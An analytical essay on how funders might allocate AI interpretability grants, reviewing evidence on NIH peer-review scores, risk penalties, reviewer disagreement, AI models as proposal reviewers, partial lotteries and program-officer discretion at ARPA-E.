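*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how the NIH at the time sent a proposal to a study section, a panel of about twenty researchers. Two to five of them read it thoroughly, wrote critiques and scored it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on its significance, innovation and approach, and on the investigator and the research environment. They also gave it an overall score, which was not an average of the other five. The whole panel then discussed the proposal, and every member gave an overall score, including the fifteen or more not assigned to read it closely. The NIH averaged these scores to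 one decimal place and multiplied by ten, so an average of 2.3 became a priority score of 23.

The assigned readers supply most of the information and also much of the noise. Suppose one reader's score is typically 1.5 points away from the score that a very large panel of careful readers would give. The average of three readers' scores would then be off by about 1.5/√3, or 0.9 points. Twenty independent readers would reduce the error to about 0.3 points, but the other members of an NIH panel are not independent because they have just listened to the same three readers.

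The NIH also converted scores to percentiles, which rank a proposal against others that the same panel reviewed. Each institute funded proposals roughly in order, starting with the lowest percentiles, until its money ran out. The highest percentile that still gets funded is called the payline. In 2013 the NIH funded 14% of applications. With a payline at the 14th percentile, a proposal at the 13th would usually get its whole grant and one at the 16th would get nothing, although the panel had barely distinguished between them.

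When the grant ended, the group could apply to renew it. Panels had better evidence for renewals because they could see what the first grant had produced. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) reports that 34.5% of renewal applications succeeded in 2015, compared with 16.1% of new ones. Interpretability schemes are too new to have had many renewals. The closest equivalent is the larger investment that Schmidt said might follow its pilot.

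### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested the NIH's scores in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), using 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps researchers publish. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents.

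Scores could be linked to results simply because reviewers favour famous scientists, who would have done well anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared increasingly similar grants. The table shows how much lower output was for grants scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points.

| Grants compared | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| All funded grants | 14.6% | 18.6% |
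| Same panel and year | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also similar publication records | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also similar careers, past grants, institutions and demographics | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The link weakened in the third row and then barely changed. It would have vanished there if reviewers had only been reading CVs, so they were evidently learning something from the proposals that the applicants' records did not show. A score that much worse also went with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% and 14% fewer patents.

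Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, replied that this was the wrong test for a modern funder because the data included many old grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile, which would not be funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. The AUROC was 0.54, so a grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. The one clear exception was grants scoring 2 or better, which earned significantly more citations than the rest.

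Both findings can be right, partly because of range restriction. A score predicts less well among cases that people have already selected for having good scores, just as entrance exams predict grades poorly at a university that admits only top scorers. The share of variation that scores explain is roughly

(slope × spread of scores ÷ spread of results)²

Scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points among all the funded grants and about 5.6 among those scoring 20 or better. This narrower spread alone cuts the share of variance that scores explain by about 70%, even if reviewers judge the best proposals as well as the others.

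The other part of the explanation is that citations vary enormously between grants for reasons no score captures. The median grant in Li and Agha's data earned 116 citations, and the standard deviation was 574. Fang and colleagues found that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. The formula then gives (9.6 × 5.6 ÷ 574)², or about 0.009, close to the 0.0078 they reported. A ten-point gap therefore goes with an average difference of 96 citations, which is large but does little to help predict which of two particular grants will do better. Some of that difference does not reflect reviewers' judgement. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines fell, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha's comparison within the same panel and year avoids that problem, so its figure of about 15% is the better estimate.

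An agency with tens of thousands of grants should want a 15% improvement, but a small funder could not tell whether it was getting one. The average NIH grant yields 291 citations, so a 15% improvement would be about 43 more. If interpretability results varied as much as the NIH's, a funder would need roughly 2,800 grants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than the 60 the Alignment Project made in its first round.

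Neither study tests whether panels are good at rejecting bad proposals, since both cover only funded grants. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. This skill may matter more in interpretability than at the NIH, because an open call in a young field probably attracts a more uneven pool of applicants. In the Alignment Project's first round, drawing up the shortlist probably did more good than choosing from it. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of proposals and then choose among them at random or by the agency's priorities.

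A more serious obstacle to applying these results is that they measure success by citations. Reviewers who can predict which research will attract attention may not be able to predict which methods will work. In early 2024, a panel that correctly predicted what would excite interpretability researchers would have favoured sparse autoencoders, shortly before simpler methods beat them on several practical tasks.

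### Whether review punishes risk

Scientists often complain that peer review favours safe projects. This is hard to test because the NIH does not normally give outside researchers its rejected proposals or its individual reviewers' scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt instead studied renewals, using data on 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. A cycle is one funded period of an R01 or a close equivalent. They used the papers from each cycle to measure how risky the work had been, then checked whether the NIH renewed the grant, which it did after 45.2% of cycles.

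Risk can mean several things, so they measured it in four ways. Two of the measures use the subject headings that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers. A pair of headings on one paper, such as a disease and a laboratory technique, represents a combination of topics. The last column shows how much less often the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of cycles than the safest tenth.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap in percentage points |
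|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing the research it built on | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Pairs of headings absent from the investigator's previous five years of work | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Pairs of headings absent from the proposals of other grantees in the same area and year | 4.0 |

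These gaps partly reflect a reward for safe work. The renewal rate was 8.9 points higher for the least disruptive tenth than for the middle group, but only 2.2 points lower for the most disruptive tenth. The most disruptive work of all did better than slightly less disruptive work.

The NIH renewed novel work more often, by about as much as it disfavoured risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted work as novel if it used pairs of headings that had first appeared together anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Novelty and risk are distinct in interpretability too. Training an ordinary probe on a model released last month is new and fairly safe, whereas fully reverse-engineering a model is an old ambition that may well fail. An earlier experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, which Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, found that evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores.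 The results may differ because reviewers of a new proposal can judge only the plan, while a renewal panel can also judge the papers that the novel work has already produced.

Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. They compared investigators of similar age, record, past funding and institution, in the same year and area, but people who take risks may differ in ways the data don't capture. Some may have chosen not to apply for renewal, although Azoulay and Greenblatt think most did. Their measure of extreme outcomes can also make a grant look risky because one of its papers was poor, which a panel could reasonably count against it. When they also adjusted for the number and quality of papers, some of the gaps shrank, but none disappeared. A statistical check suggested that unmeasured factors would have to matter more than the measured ones to fully explain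 the gaps.

Other gaps in the data probably hide part of the penalty. The study leaves out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures, and it cannot include risky proposals that never won a first grant. Its method also requires assuming that a project's riskiness carries over from one cycle to the next.

It is harder to tell whether the NIH is too cautious, since a funder can have good reasons to prefer safe work. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that panels should be most tolerant of risk where nobody can judge a project's value in advance, as with new investigators or new topics. Instead, the penalty tended to be larger in those cases, although for the most novel work this was clear on only two of the four measures. They also found that papers from riskier renewed grants received more citations in patents, as one would expect if panels had held risky work to a higher standard.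 This second argument is weaker because it compares all the renewed grants, not just those that barely succeeded, so a few very successful projects could raise the risky group's average even if panels treated everyone alike. On one measure, extreme outcomes, the result also reversed when they accounted for earlier productivity.

For interpretability, the finding on pivoting matters most. The penalty was about as large when the original proposal had announced the change of direction. Suppose a group won a grant in 2024 to improve sparse autoencoders, then switched to probes when probes performed better. That would be a sensible response to the evidence, but a panel that behaved like the NIH's might still mark the group down. A funder could tell reviewers to count such a change in the group's favour, though nobody has shown that this works. The NIH has instead created separate schemes for high-risk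 research, but in 2021 they made only 106 awards, equal to 1.4% of its R01-type grants. Other funders, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, avoid the problem by supporting people rather than projects.

### What to do when reviewers disagree

Averaging scores may cause some of this caution. A bold proposal that divides a panel can get the same average as one that leaves every reviewer indifferent. Carson and colleagues asked active biomedical researchers who had won NIH funding how they would use the scores instead of averaging them. Each participant saw the abstracts of four real NIH projects, with thirty invented reviewer scores for each, and ranked the projects for funding, repeating the task four times in all. The experimenters varied the scores independently of the projects, so they could separate a preference for disagreement among reviewers from a preference for particular projects.

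The participants preferred projects that divided reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance, the usual measure of how far scores spread. If the scale is turned round so that 9 is best, their rule was approximately

value = average score + 0.1 × variance

Suppose five reviewers all give one proposal a 7, and give another 9, 9, 7, 5 and 4. The NIH's rule favours the first, by 7.0 to 6.8. But the second proposal's scores have a variance of about 4.2, so the scientists' rule gives it 7.2 and ranks it higher. Participants also favoured proposals with extra scores at the top of the range, but they did not particularly favour those that split the panel into two opposing groups.

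Specialists were more favorable than other participants toward proposals on which reviewers disagreed. This is encouraging for a small field whose reviewers are nearly all insiders, because earlier research found that scientists judge proposals in their own area more harshly. In a separate experiment, participants whose budgets were cut tended to drop the disputed projects, but those given more money added few of them.

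Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' rule to four sets of proposal scores, three of them from earlier studies. Using the specialists' preferences changed an average of 10% of funding decisions when money was tight, and up to 20% in some settings. Using the whole sample's preferences changed an average of 5%.

These are preferences about imaginary decisions, and the participants had nothing to lose. The experiment does not show that disputed projects turn out better, and outsiders can't check because the NIH refuses to share individual scores. Interpretability funders would also face a practical difficulty, since thirty scores give a fair picture of how divided a field is, but with three reviewers, one person's mistake can look like deep disagreement.

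### How far AI safety researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide direct evidence on such mistakes in *TASTE*, which describes a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They first had to find out how well experienced people agree, so they recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

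The measure was how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals, so guessing would give about 50%. Overall, they agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, so discussion did not improve agreement in general. The headline improvement, to 68%, applies only to judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Confident judgements had agreed 59% of the time beforehand, so discussion seems to have helped when someone was already sure. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, however, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

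Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained, and estimated agreement on these was 77%. This shows that researchers can often agree when a confident researcher sees a clear difference between two proposals. Funders should not assume similar agreement on proposals near the payline, where differences are small and reviewers are often unsure. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark also depends heavily on one person's taste.

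The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Confusing text accounted for another 6%, doubts about whether a proposal answered the question for 5%, and ignorance of earlier work for 9%. Together these causes account for more than a third of disagreements, and a funder would gain nothing by rewarding them. Larger shares came from different expectations about what would work (23%) and different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). These disagreements might point to a bold idea. A panel that wants to give disputed proposals a bonus should therefore do so after discussion, when members have had a chance to correct their mistakes.

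In *TASTE*, each researcher had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The proposals were 200 to 250 words long and named no applicants. The results therefore apply best to early screening, such as the 300-word inquiry that Coefficient Giving requests, though a real funder would also know who was applying. The proposals that inspired the questions came from AI control, scalable oversight and deliberately misaligned test models rather than interpretability. But interpretability researchers disagree openly about which methods work, so there is little reason to expect more agreement from them.

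*TASTE* measures only how much researchers agree. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so ten researchers who shared a mistaken enthusiasm would have scored very well. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a standard that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions. They gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard is also imperfect, because what a field publishes next may not be what it should have worked on.

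### AI models as reviewers

If models could judge proposals well, senior people in a small field could save a great deal of time. But the best model that Baig and colleagues tried, Claude Fable 5, matched human preferences on 60% of the pairs of proposals, just above chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

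Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and compared how efficiently they designed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human attempts with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. So a model that is good at designing experiments for a fixed problem may be poor at choosing which of two projects to fund. Funders might still use models as assistants, to point out earlier work that a reviewer has missed or a passage that a reviewer has misread. The discussions in *TASTE* suggest that such errors are common enough that this is worth trying, and a funder could test it cheaply by giving the model's notes to half of its reviewers.

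## Partial lotteries

Review panels can usually tell a sound proposal from a bad one, but near the payline they often have to choose between proposals they can barely tell apart. A partial lottery makes that choice by random draw. In *Research Funding*, a widely cited case for the idea, Fang and Casadevall (2016) argued that panels can't rank the best proposals accurately and that low paylines magnify reviewers' biases, so a draw would be fairer and would bring in a wider range of scientists. New Zealand's Health Research Council had begun drawing lots in 2013, and funders in several European countries have since followed.

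### Where the draw comes

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and enough money for 15. The most cautious design uses a lottery only to break ties at the funding line. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe how the Swiss National Science Foundation does this. A statistical model uses the reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's quality, with an uncertainty range. In this example, the 15th-best estimate would be the provisional funding line. The foundation funds every proposal whose whole range is above the line, rejects every proposal whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest. The funder in the example might fund 8 proposals outright, reject 72, and draw lots among the other 20 for the remaining 7 grants.

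Other funders draw lots among all the fundable proposals, so the panel decides only whether each one is good enough. If 45 of the 100 proposals pass, each has a one in three chance of being funded. Goldberg and colleagues list the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation among the users of this design. The design is simple, but the best proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed, so the funder may reject a proposal that every reviewer preferred to one of the winners.

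Funding outstanding proposals without a lottery reduces that risk. In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas scheme, a jury picks some proposals for immediate funding, and the fund then selects about the same number by lottery from the others that the jury judged worthy.

A German foundation that supports university teaching draws lots before review. Applicants submit a short expression of interest, the foundation randomly selects who may write a full proposal, and reviewers then choose among the full proposals. This saves far more work than the other designs, but the foundation doesn't consider quality when it draws lots.

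### What applicants spend on competing

Economic theory offers a reason for drawing lots that has little to do with fairness, which is to reduce the work applicants waste on proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a grant call as a contest in which applicants compete by working on their proposals. Much of that work is lost to science because the funder wants the research, not the proposals. As competition gets harder, the lost work can grow until it offsets most of the grants' value.

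In the paper's main example, each researcher has an idea with a scientific value v between 0.25 and 1. Poor ideas are more common than good ones, and the share of ideas worth more than v is (16/9)(1 − v)². To write a proposal of strength x, an applicant gives up an amount of other research proportional to x²/v. Applicants with better ideas give up less to write equally strong proposals, which is why panels can learn something about ideas from proposals. The calculation is easiest if panels rank proposals perfectly and applicants want grants only for the science.

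If the funder can support a share p of the researchers, the weakest idea it funds has the value

v* = 1 − 0.75√p

which is 0.50 at a 45% payline and 0.71 at 15%. Researchers just below the line would also like a grant, and competition from them forces the applicant at the line to spend as much on the proposal as the grant is worth. Applicants with better ideas match that proposal's strength and go no further, since a stronger proposal would win nothing extra. They can do so more cheaply, at a cost of v*²/v. Researchers with ideas below the line don't apply. Averaging over the winners gives

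value per grant = 1 − 0.5√p

waste per grant = 2v*² × [ln(1/v*) − (1 − v*)] ÷ (1 − v*)²

The table also includes a payline of 7.5%, roughly the success rate in the Alignment Project's first round.

| Scheme | Value per grant | Waste per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 45% payline | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Contest, 15% payline | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Contest, 7.5% payline | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
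| Lottery among the top 45%, funding 15% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery keeps the higher net gain because applicants compete only for a ticket. With 100 researchers and 15 grants, 45 qualify and each has a one in three chance of winning. A ticket is worth a third of a grant, so each spends a third as much on the proposal as in a contest with 45 grants. With three ticket holders per grant, the waste per grant is back to 0.38. In total, the contest for 15 grants funds research worth 12.1 and wastes 9.4, for a gain of 2.7, while the lottery funds research worth 10.0 and wastes 5.7, for a gain of 4.2.

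Making proposals easier to write doesn't help in this model, because applicants respond by writing stronger ones. Gross and Bergstrom cite two cases consistent with this. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short preliminary stage in 2012, partly to save applicants work, but total workload barely changed. AI writing tools could also fail to reduce applicants' work. If they also made it as easy to write a convincing proposal for a poor idea as for a good one, the net gain at a 15% payline would fall from 0.18 to 0.10.

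Private rewards further increase the contest's waste. If a grant also brings its winner prestige or a promotion worth 0.25, waste at a 15% payline rises to 0.85, which is more than the funded research is worth.

The lottery lowers the value of the average funded project from 0.81 to 0.66, so a foundation that cared only about its own grants would keep the contest. That would be short-sighted in interpretability, because senior researchers often write the proposals, and their time is the field's scarcest resource.

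A better argument for the contest is that ideas may vary more in value than Gross and Bergstrom's example assumes. They chose their numbers for illustration, and their best idea is worth only four times as much as their worst. If values instead follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which the top 1% of ideas are worth at least ten times the minimum, the same model gives a net gain of about 3.4 at a 15% payline and 2.0 at 45%, so the contest does better. A funder who believes that a few interpretability projects will matter far more than the rest should therefore be wary of drawing lots, provided that its reviewers can recognise those projects. The NIH evidence gives little reason to expect that they can, except perhaps at the very top, where a bypass would fund the projects without a draw. Gross and Bergstrom also point out that poor judgement by reviewers limits wasted effort,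 because applicants gain little from polishing a proposal if the panel can't see the difference.

### Whether the effort is really wasted

In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2024) questions whether work on proposals is a loss to science. Applicants often have to run a pilot study or think through a design, and they tend to publish on their proposed topics whether or not they win. Myers cites a survey in which US scientists said about 38% of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

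Myers's own evidence comes from a survey of 2,640 American professors, who forecast how they would spend their time over the next five years. On average, they expected to spend 7 hours a week raising funds and 19.5 on research. Among professors with similar expected funding and other characteristics, those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research. Each planned hour of teaching or administration took more time away from research than an hour of fundraising did. This is weak evidence that proposals are useful, since the figures are forecasts, only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and someone with an exciting idea may plan more of both fundraising and research. Myers acknowledges that the data have significant limitations.

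His argument still shows that the contest model leaves out the benefits of proposal writing to other people. Gross and Bergstrom assume that applicants recoup a third of their effort by sharpening their ideas, but the size of this share has no effect on waste, because applicants who benefit from writing write more. Applicants don't consider benefits to others when deciding how hard to work, so those benefits would offset some of the waste. In the example above, the ordinary contest at a 15% payline would do better than the lottery if each unit of waste also produced at least 0.42 units of value for others.

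Interpretability funders can influence that number. A polished account of a project's significance helps nobody once the panel has rejected the project, but a small experiment might. A funder could ask each applicant to try a probe on an open-weight model and publish the code and result with the proposal, so that other researchers could use the work even if the proposal isn't funded.

### How to set the odds

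Most lotteries in use give every proposal in the pool the same chance, so the chance of funding jumps sharply at the edge of the pool. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) illustrates this with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal wins outright, two have even odds of getting the other award, and five have no chance. If one reviewer gives the best of those five one more point, it joins the pool. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the chances of the two already there fall from one in two to one in three. The funder drew lots because it didn't trust small differences in scores, but a single point still changes the chances of three proposals substantially.

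Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each proposal's chance rise steadily with its score:

1. Combine each proposal's reviews into one score between 0 and 1, such as the average.
2. Multiply every score by the same number, the slope. A steep slope gives results close to an ordinary ranking, and a shallow one gives results close to an equal draw.
3. Add one shared number, the shift, to every result. Then change anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The results are the proposals' chances, and the right shift is the one that makes them add up to the number of awards.
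4. Draw that number of winners by a method that gives each proposal exactly its calculated chance.

Goldberg and colleagues work through a case with four candidates and two awards. The slope is 2 and the shift is −0.6.

| Candidate | Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 or less | 0 or less | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 or more | 1 or more | 1 |

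The chances add up to two, the number of programs funded. D is certain to be funded, A has no chance, and the draw decides between B and C. Compared with funding C and D, the funder gives up 0.06 points on average, because one time in five it funds B, which scores 0.4, instead of C, which scores 0.7.

Now suppose D's score is 0.9 and a reviewer's change of mind raises B's score from 0.4 to 0.5. With the old shift, the chances would add up to 2.2, so the funder lowers the shift to −0.7. B's chance rises to 0.3 and C's falls to 0.7, and neither changes suddenly. The funder chooses the slope based on how much influence one review may have. If each score is the average of r reviews, a slope of L × r/2 guarantees that changing one review by some amount changes the chances by a total of at most L times that amount. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same guarantee can do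 much better in the worst case.

The same three researchers had proposed a different method, MERIT, in their 2025 paper. It uses a range for each proposal, such as its lowest to highest reviewer score, and treats one proposal as better than another only when their ranges don't overlap. Suppose P's scores run from 7 to 9, Q's from 3 to 8, and R's and S's both from 4 to 6. P is clearly better than R and S, but Q could be the best of the four or the worst. MERIT sets each proposal's odds of funding so that the worst result under any ranking that fits these ranges is as good as possible. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

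With one award, the best proposal must be P or Q, so each gets a one in two chance. With two awards, P is certain to be in the top two and the other could be Q, R or S, so P is funded outright and the other three each get a one in three chance. The larger budget has lowered Q's chance, which would be hard to explain to Q's applicants. The Swiss method can also lower a proposal's chance when the budget grows, but the Clipped Linear Lottery can't as long as its slope stays the same.

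Goldberg and colleagues tested the methods on real reviews, including those from two large machine-learning conferences. Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They searched for the most disruptive change, so a typical change would have less effect. They measured quality by the reviewers' own scores, so the tests can't show which method picks better research.

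Their 2025 paper shows that a funder that knows the probabilities linking scores to true quality never gains by drawing lots, because it can fund the proposals with the highest expected value. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify a lottery. A lottery makes sense only if the funder distrusts its own probabilities or wants something else from the draw, such as less wasted effort, less bias or a fair comparison between winners and losers.

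For interpretability, the Clipped Linear Lottery is probably the better of the two methods. The AI safety researchers in the *TASTE* experiment barely agreed on which of two proposals was better, so with MERIT most ranges would overlap and the result would be close to an equal draw. The Clipped Linear Lottery requires the funder to believe that a proposal scored 0.7 is better than one scored 0.4, but it limits the damage from one careless or hostile review, which is valuable in such a small field.

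### Results in Austria, Germany and Britain

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas scheme supports risky, early-stage research with grants of up to about €175,000 for two years. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scheme made 107 grants from 1,135 applications in five calls. Board members and an international jury read the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. After the jury has chosen the outright winners, the fund draws the remaining winners using sealed letters. Winners never learn whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot. Among rejected applicants, only those who lost the draw may try again in the next call.

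Citations varied more among projects funded by 1000 Ideas than among the fund's ordinary project grants, with standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.45 after statistical adjustment. Vingre and colleagues take this as a sign that the scheme supports riskier work, which should produce more failures and more great successes. But rejected applicants to the two schemes showed a gap about four-fifths as large (2.97 and 2.52), although it was not statistically significant. Much of the wider spread therefore probably comes from the kind of researcher who applies to 1000 Ideas, and little from the lottery.

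In a survey of awardees, 21% of the 56 who answered said a major approach or hypothesis had failed. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at about a quarter. Both figures understate the failure rate, because another 45% of respondents said their projects were still under way. Among those who gave a definite yes or no, nearly two in five reported a failure. That is a believable rate for a scheme that asks for risky ideas, though it doesn't show that the successes were worth the cost. The evaluation found no clear average effect on citations, but winners went on to combine fields in new ways more often than rejected applicants did.

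Vingre and colleagues also found that novelty mattered more for success under the lottery and past citations mattered less. They call this evidence indicative, because few proposals reached the draw. A fair draw ignores both novelty and past citations, so any preference for novel work must come from the proposals that the jury let into the pool. The evaluation also can't separate the effects of the lottery from those of the accompanying anonymous review and small grants. The fund's response, FWF's *1000 Ideas Evaluation*, includes plans to document negative results, which interpretability funders could usefully copy.

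The German lottery before review ran in 2023 and 2024 in Freiraum, a scheme that funds new approaches to university teaching. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 round. The foundation received 6,033 expressions of interest, each of at most 1,500 characters, and drew 500 at random. Those applicants submitted 461 full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 for funding.

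Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.19 million in working time and that an ordinary call for full proposals would have cost €13.13 million, so the lottery saved 68%. The larger figure is hypothetical and depends on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal anyway. Applicants and their colleagues reported spending nearly 11 hours on each expression of interest and 72 on each full proposal. If the survey respondents were typical, the expressions of interest still took about 65,000 hours in total, twice as many as the full proposals.

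Women made up 40.8% of applicants and 38.0% of winners in 2022, when the foundation accepted proposals in order of arrival until it had enough. In 2024, with the lottery in place, they made up 45.1% of applicants and 47.4% of winners. Having to submit early may be especially hard for people with children or little support, so dropping the first-come, first-served rule may have contributed as much to the improvement as introducing the lottery. The evidence that women's share of winners rose is also weak, because the increase was barely significant in a one-sided test.

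Of the applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% an ordinary call. They liked the lottery's lighter workload but expected an ordinary call to be fairer and to fund better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but Luebber and colleagues could not read the proposals and so could not judge their quality. They also had a stake in the result, having argued for this design in an earlier article, *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*.

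Other funders report changes in the same direction. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women submitted one in six approved proposals before 2017 and one in four under partial randomisation, in line with their overall participation. The British Academy extended its own trial in April 2025 and announced that both applicants and award holders had become more diverse. The draw could have affected who applied in its first round only if people knew about it in advance, and a rise in diversity over several years could also reflect wider changes in British universities. None of these schemes offers good evidence about whether lotteries lead to better research.

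### When few proposals are fundable

A lottery is useful only when there are more fundable proposals than grants, which may not always be the case in interpretability. Suppose a call for research on lie detectors draws 40 proposals, of which 8 are sound, and the funder has money for 10. The funder should support all 8 and keep the rest of the money. Adding weaker proposals in order to hold a lottery would only fund worse research. The rapid growth of AI safety funding makes it more likely that funders will have more grants than sound proposals.

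A partial lottery may gain little even when a call is crowded. If all 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist were fundable, drawing lots among them for its 60 grants would have raised the net gain per grant in Gross and Bergstrom's example only from 0.13 to 0.16. The gain is small because most of the competition was for a place on the shortlist. To save much effort, the funder would have to include several hundred applications in the draw, and so many are unlikely to have deserved money.

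Drawing lots before review would be the worst choice for a specialised call. If only five groups in the world can do the work and each has a one in ten chance of an invitation, there is a 59% chance that none of them will get to write a proposal. The German foundation could accept odds like these because it had thousands of applicants and no particular project in mind. An interpretability funder might reasonably draw lots before review for small grants to newcomers, where many applicants look alike and little depends on any one choice.

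For larger grants, a draw among the last few proposals could still avoid an argument between reviewers who are also the applicants' colleagues and rivals. Applicants who lose a draw also know that their proposal was good enough and can submit it again, whereas those rejected on points may abandon a sound idea. A draw also creates comparable groups of winners and losers. Researchers in New Zealand have used such groups to measure the effect of grants, but a single interpretability call would produce groups too small to show much.

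With so few grants, a lottery can also split them between research programs differently from how the funder intended. Suppose a funder wants to split four grants equally between research on probes and research on tracing behaviour to training data, and each program has six fundable proposals. A single draw from all 12 would give at least three grants to one program 55% of the time. The funder can avoid this by holding a separate draw for each program, with two grants in each.

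## Program officers, regranters and fast grants

Much AI safety philanthropy trusts a few well-informed people to choose grants, whereas a partial lottery limits how much depends on anyone's fine judgement. Some of these people are a foundation's own program officers, and others are regranters, outsiders who receive a budget from a donor to give away. They can decide within weeks and back an idea that would divide a panel. But applicants often never learn why they were rejected, and one person's mistaken belief can affect every grant that person makes.

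### From inquiry to decision

Suppose the university group that wants to test probes on lies researchers did not plant applies to Coefficient Giving's technical safety call. If its short inquiry gets an encouraging reply, a program officer can phone the group to ask why it chose a particular model, check with another lab whether the method has already failed there, and suggest dropping half the plan. An NIH panel can do none of this because it reviews a finished document. The group gets a decision within about three months of applying.

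NIH applicants wait 200 to 600 days for funding. At that pace, a group that applied in January 2026 for money to extend Activation Oracles would have waited until at least July. In May, Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which don't need the training questions that Activation Oracles rely on, so the group would have had to rethink its plan before the money arrived.

The officer's expertise can also bias their grants. If the officer overrates sparse autoencoders, every proposal to improve them benefits, and the error does not average out however many grants the officer makes. On a panel, other reviewers may correct one member's error. The people the officer phones may not, because in a field this small they probably read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms.

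### How ARPA-E's directors used reviewers' scores

The best evidence on discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US agency for risky energy technology modelled on DARPA. It hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a program around a specific target and invites short concept papers, which outside experts review. The agency then encourages some applicants to submit full proposals, which a new set of experts scores from 1 to 5. Applicants can reply to the criticisms before the program director recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. The National Academies, in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), concluded that this culture of autonomy encourages risk taking.

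*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with those a panel's ranking would have produced. This was possible because the agency collects review scores but isn't bound by them. The study covers 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. The directors selected 31% of them.

They counted how many funded projects would have been rejected if each program had simply funded the proposals with the best average scores. For a program that funded nine proposals, that meant any project outside the top nine. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would have been rejected. The share would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so the directors gave reviewers' opinions some weight.

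The directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer scored highly. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, each extra point on the highest score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, but this could be a coincidence because the researchers tested fifteen words.

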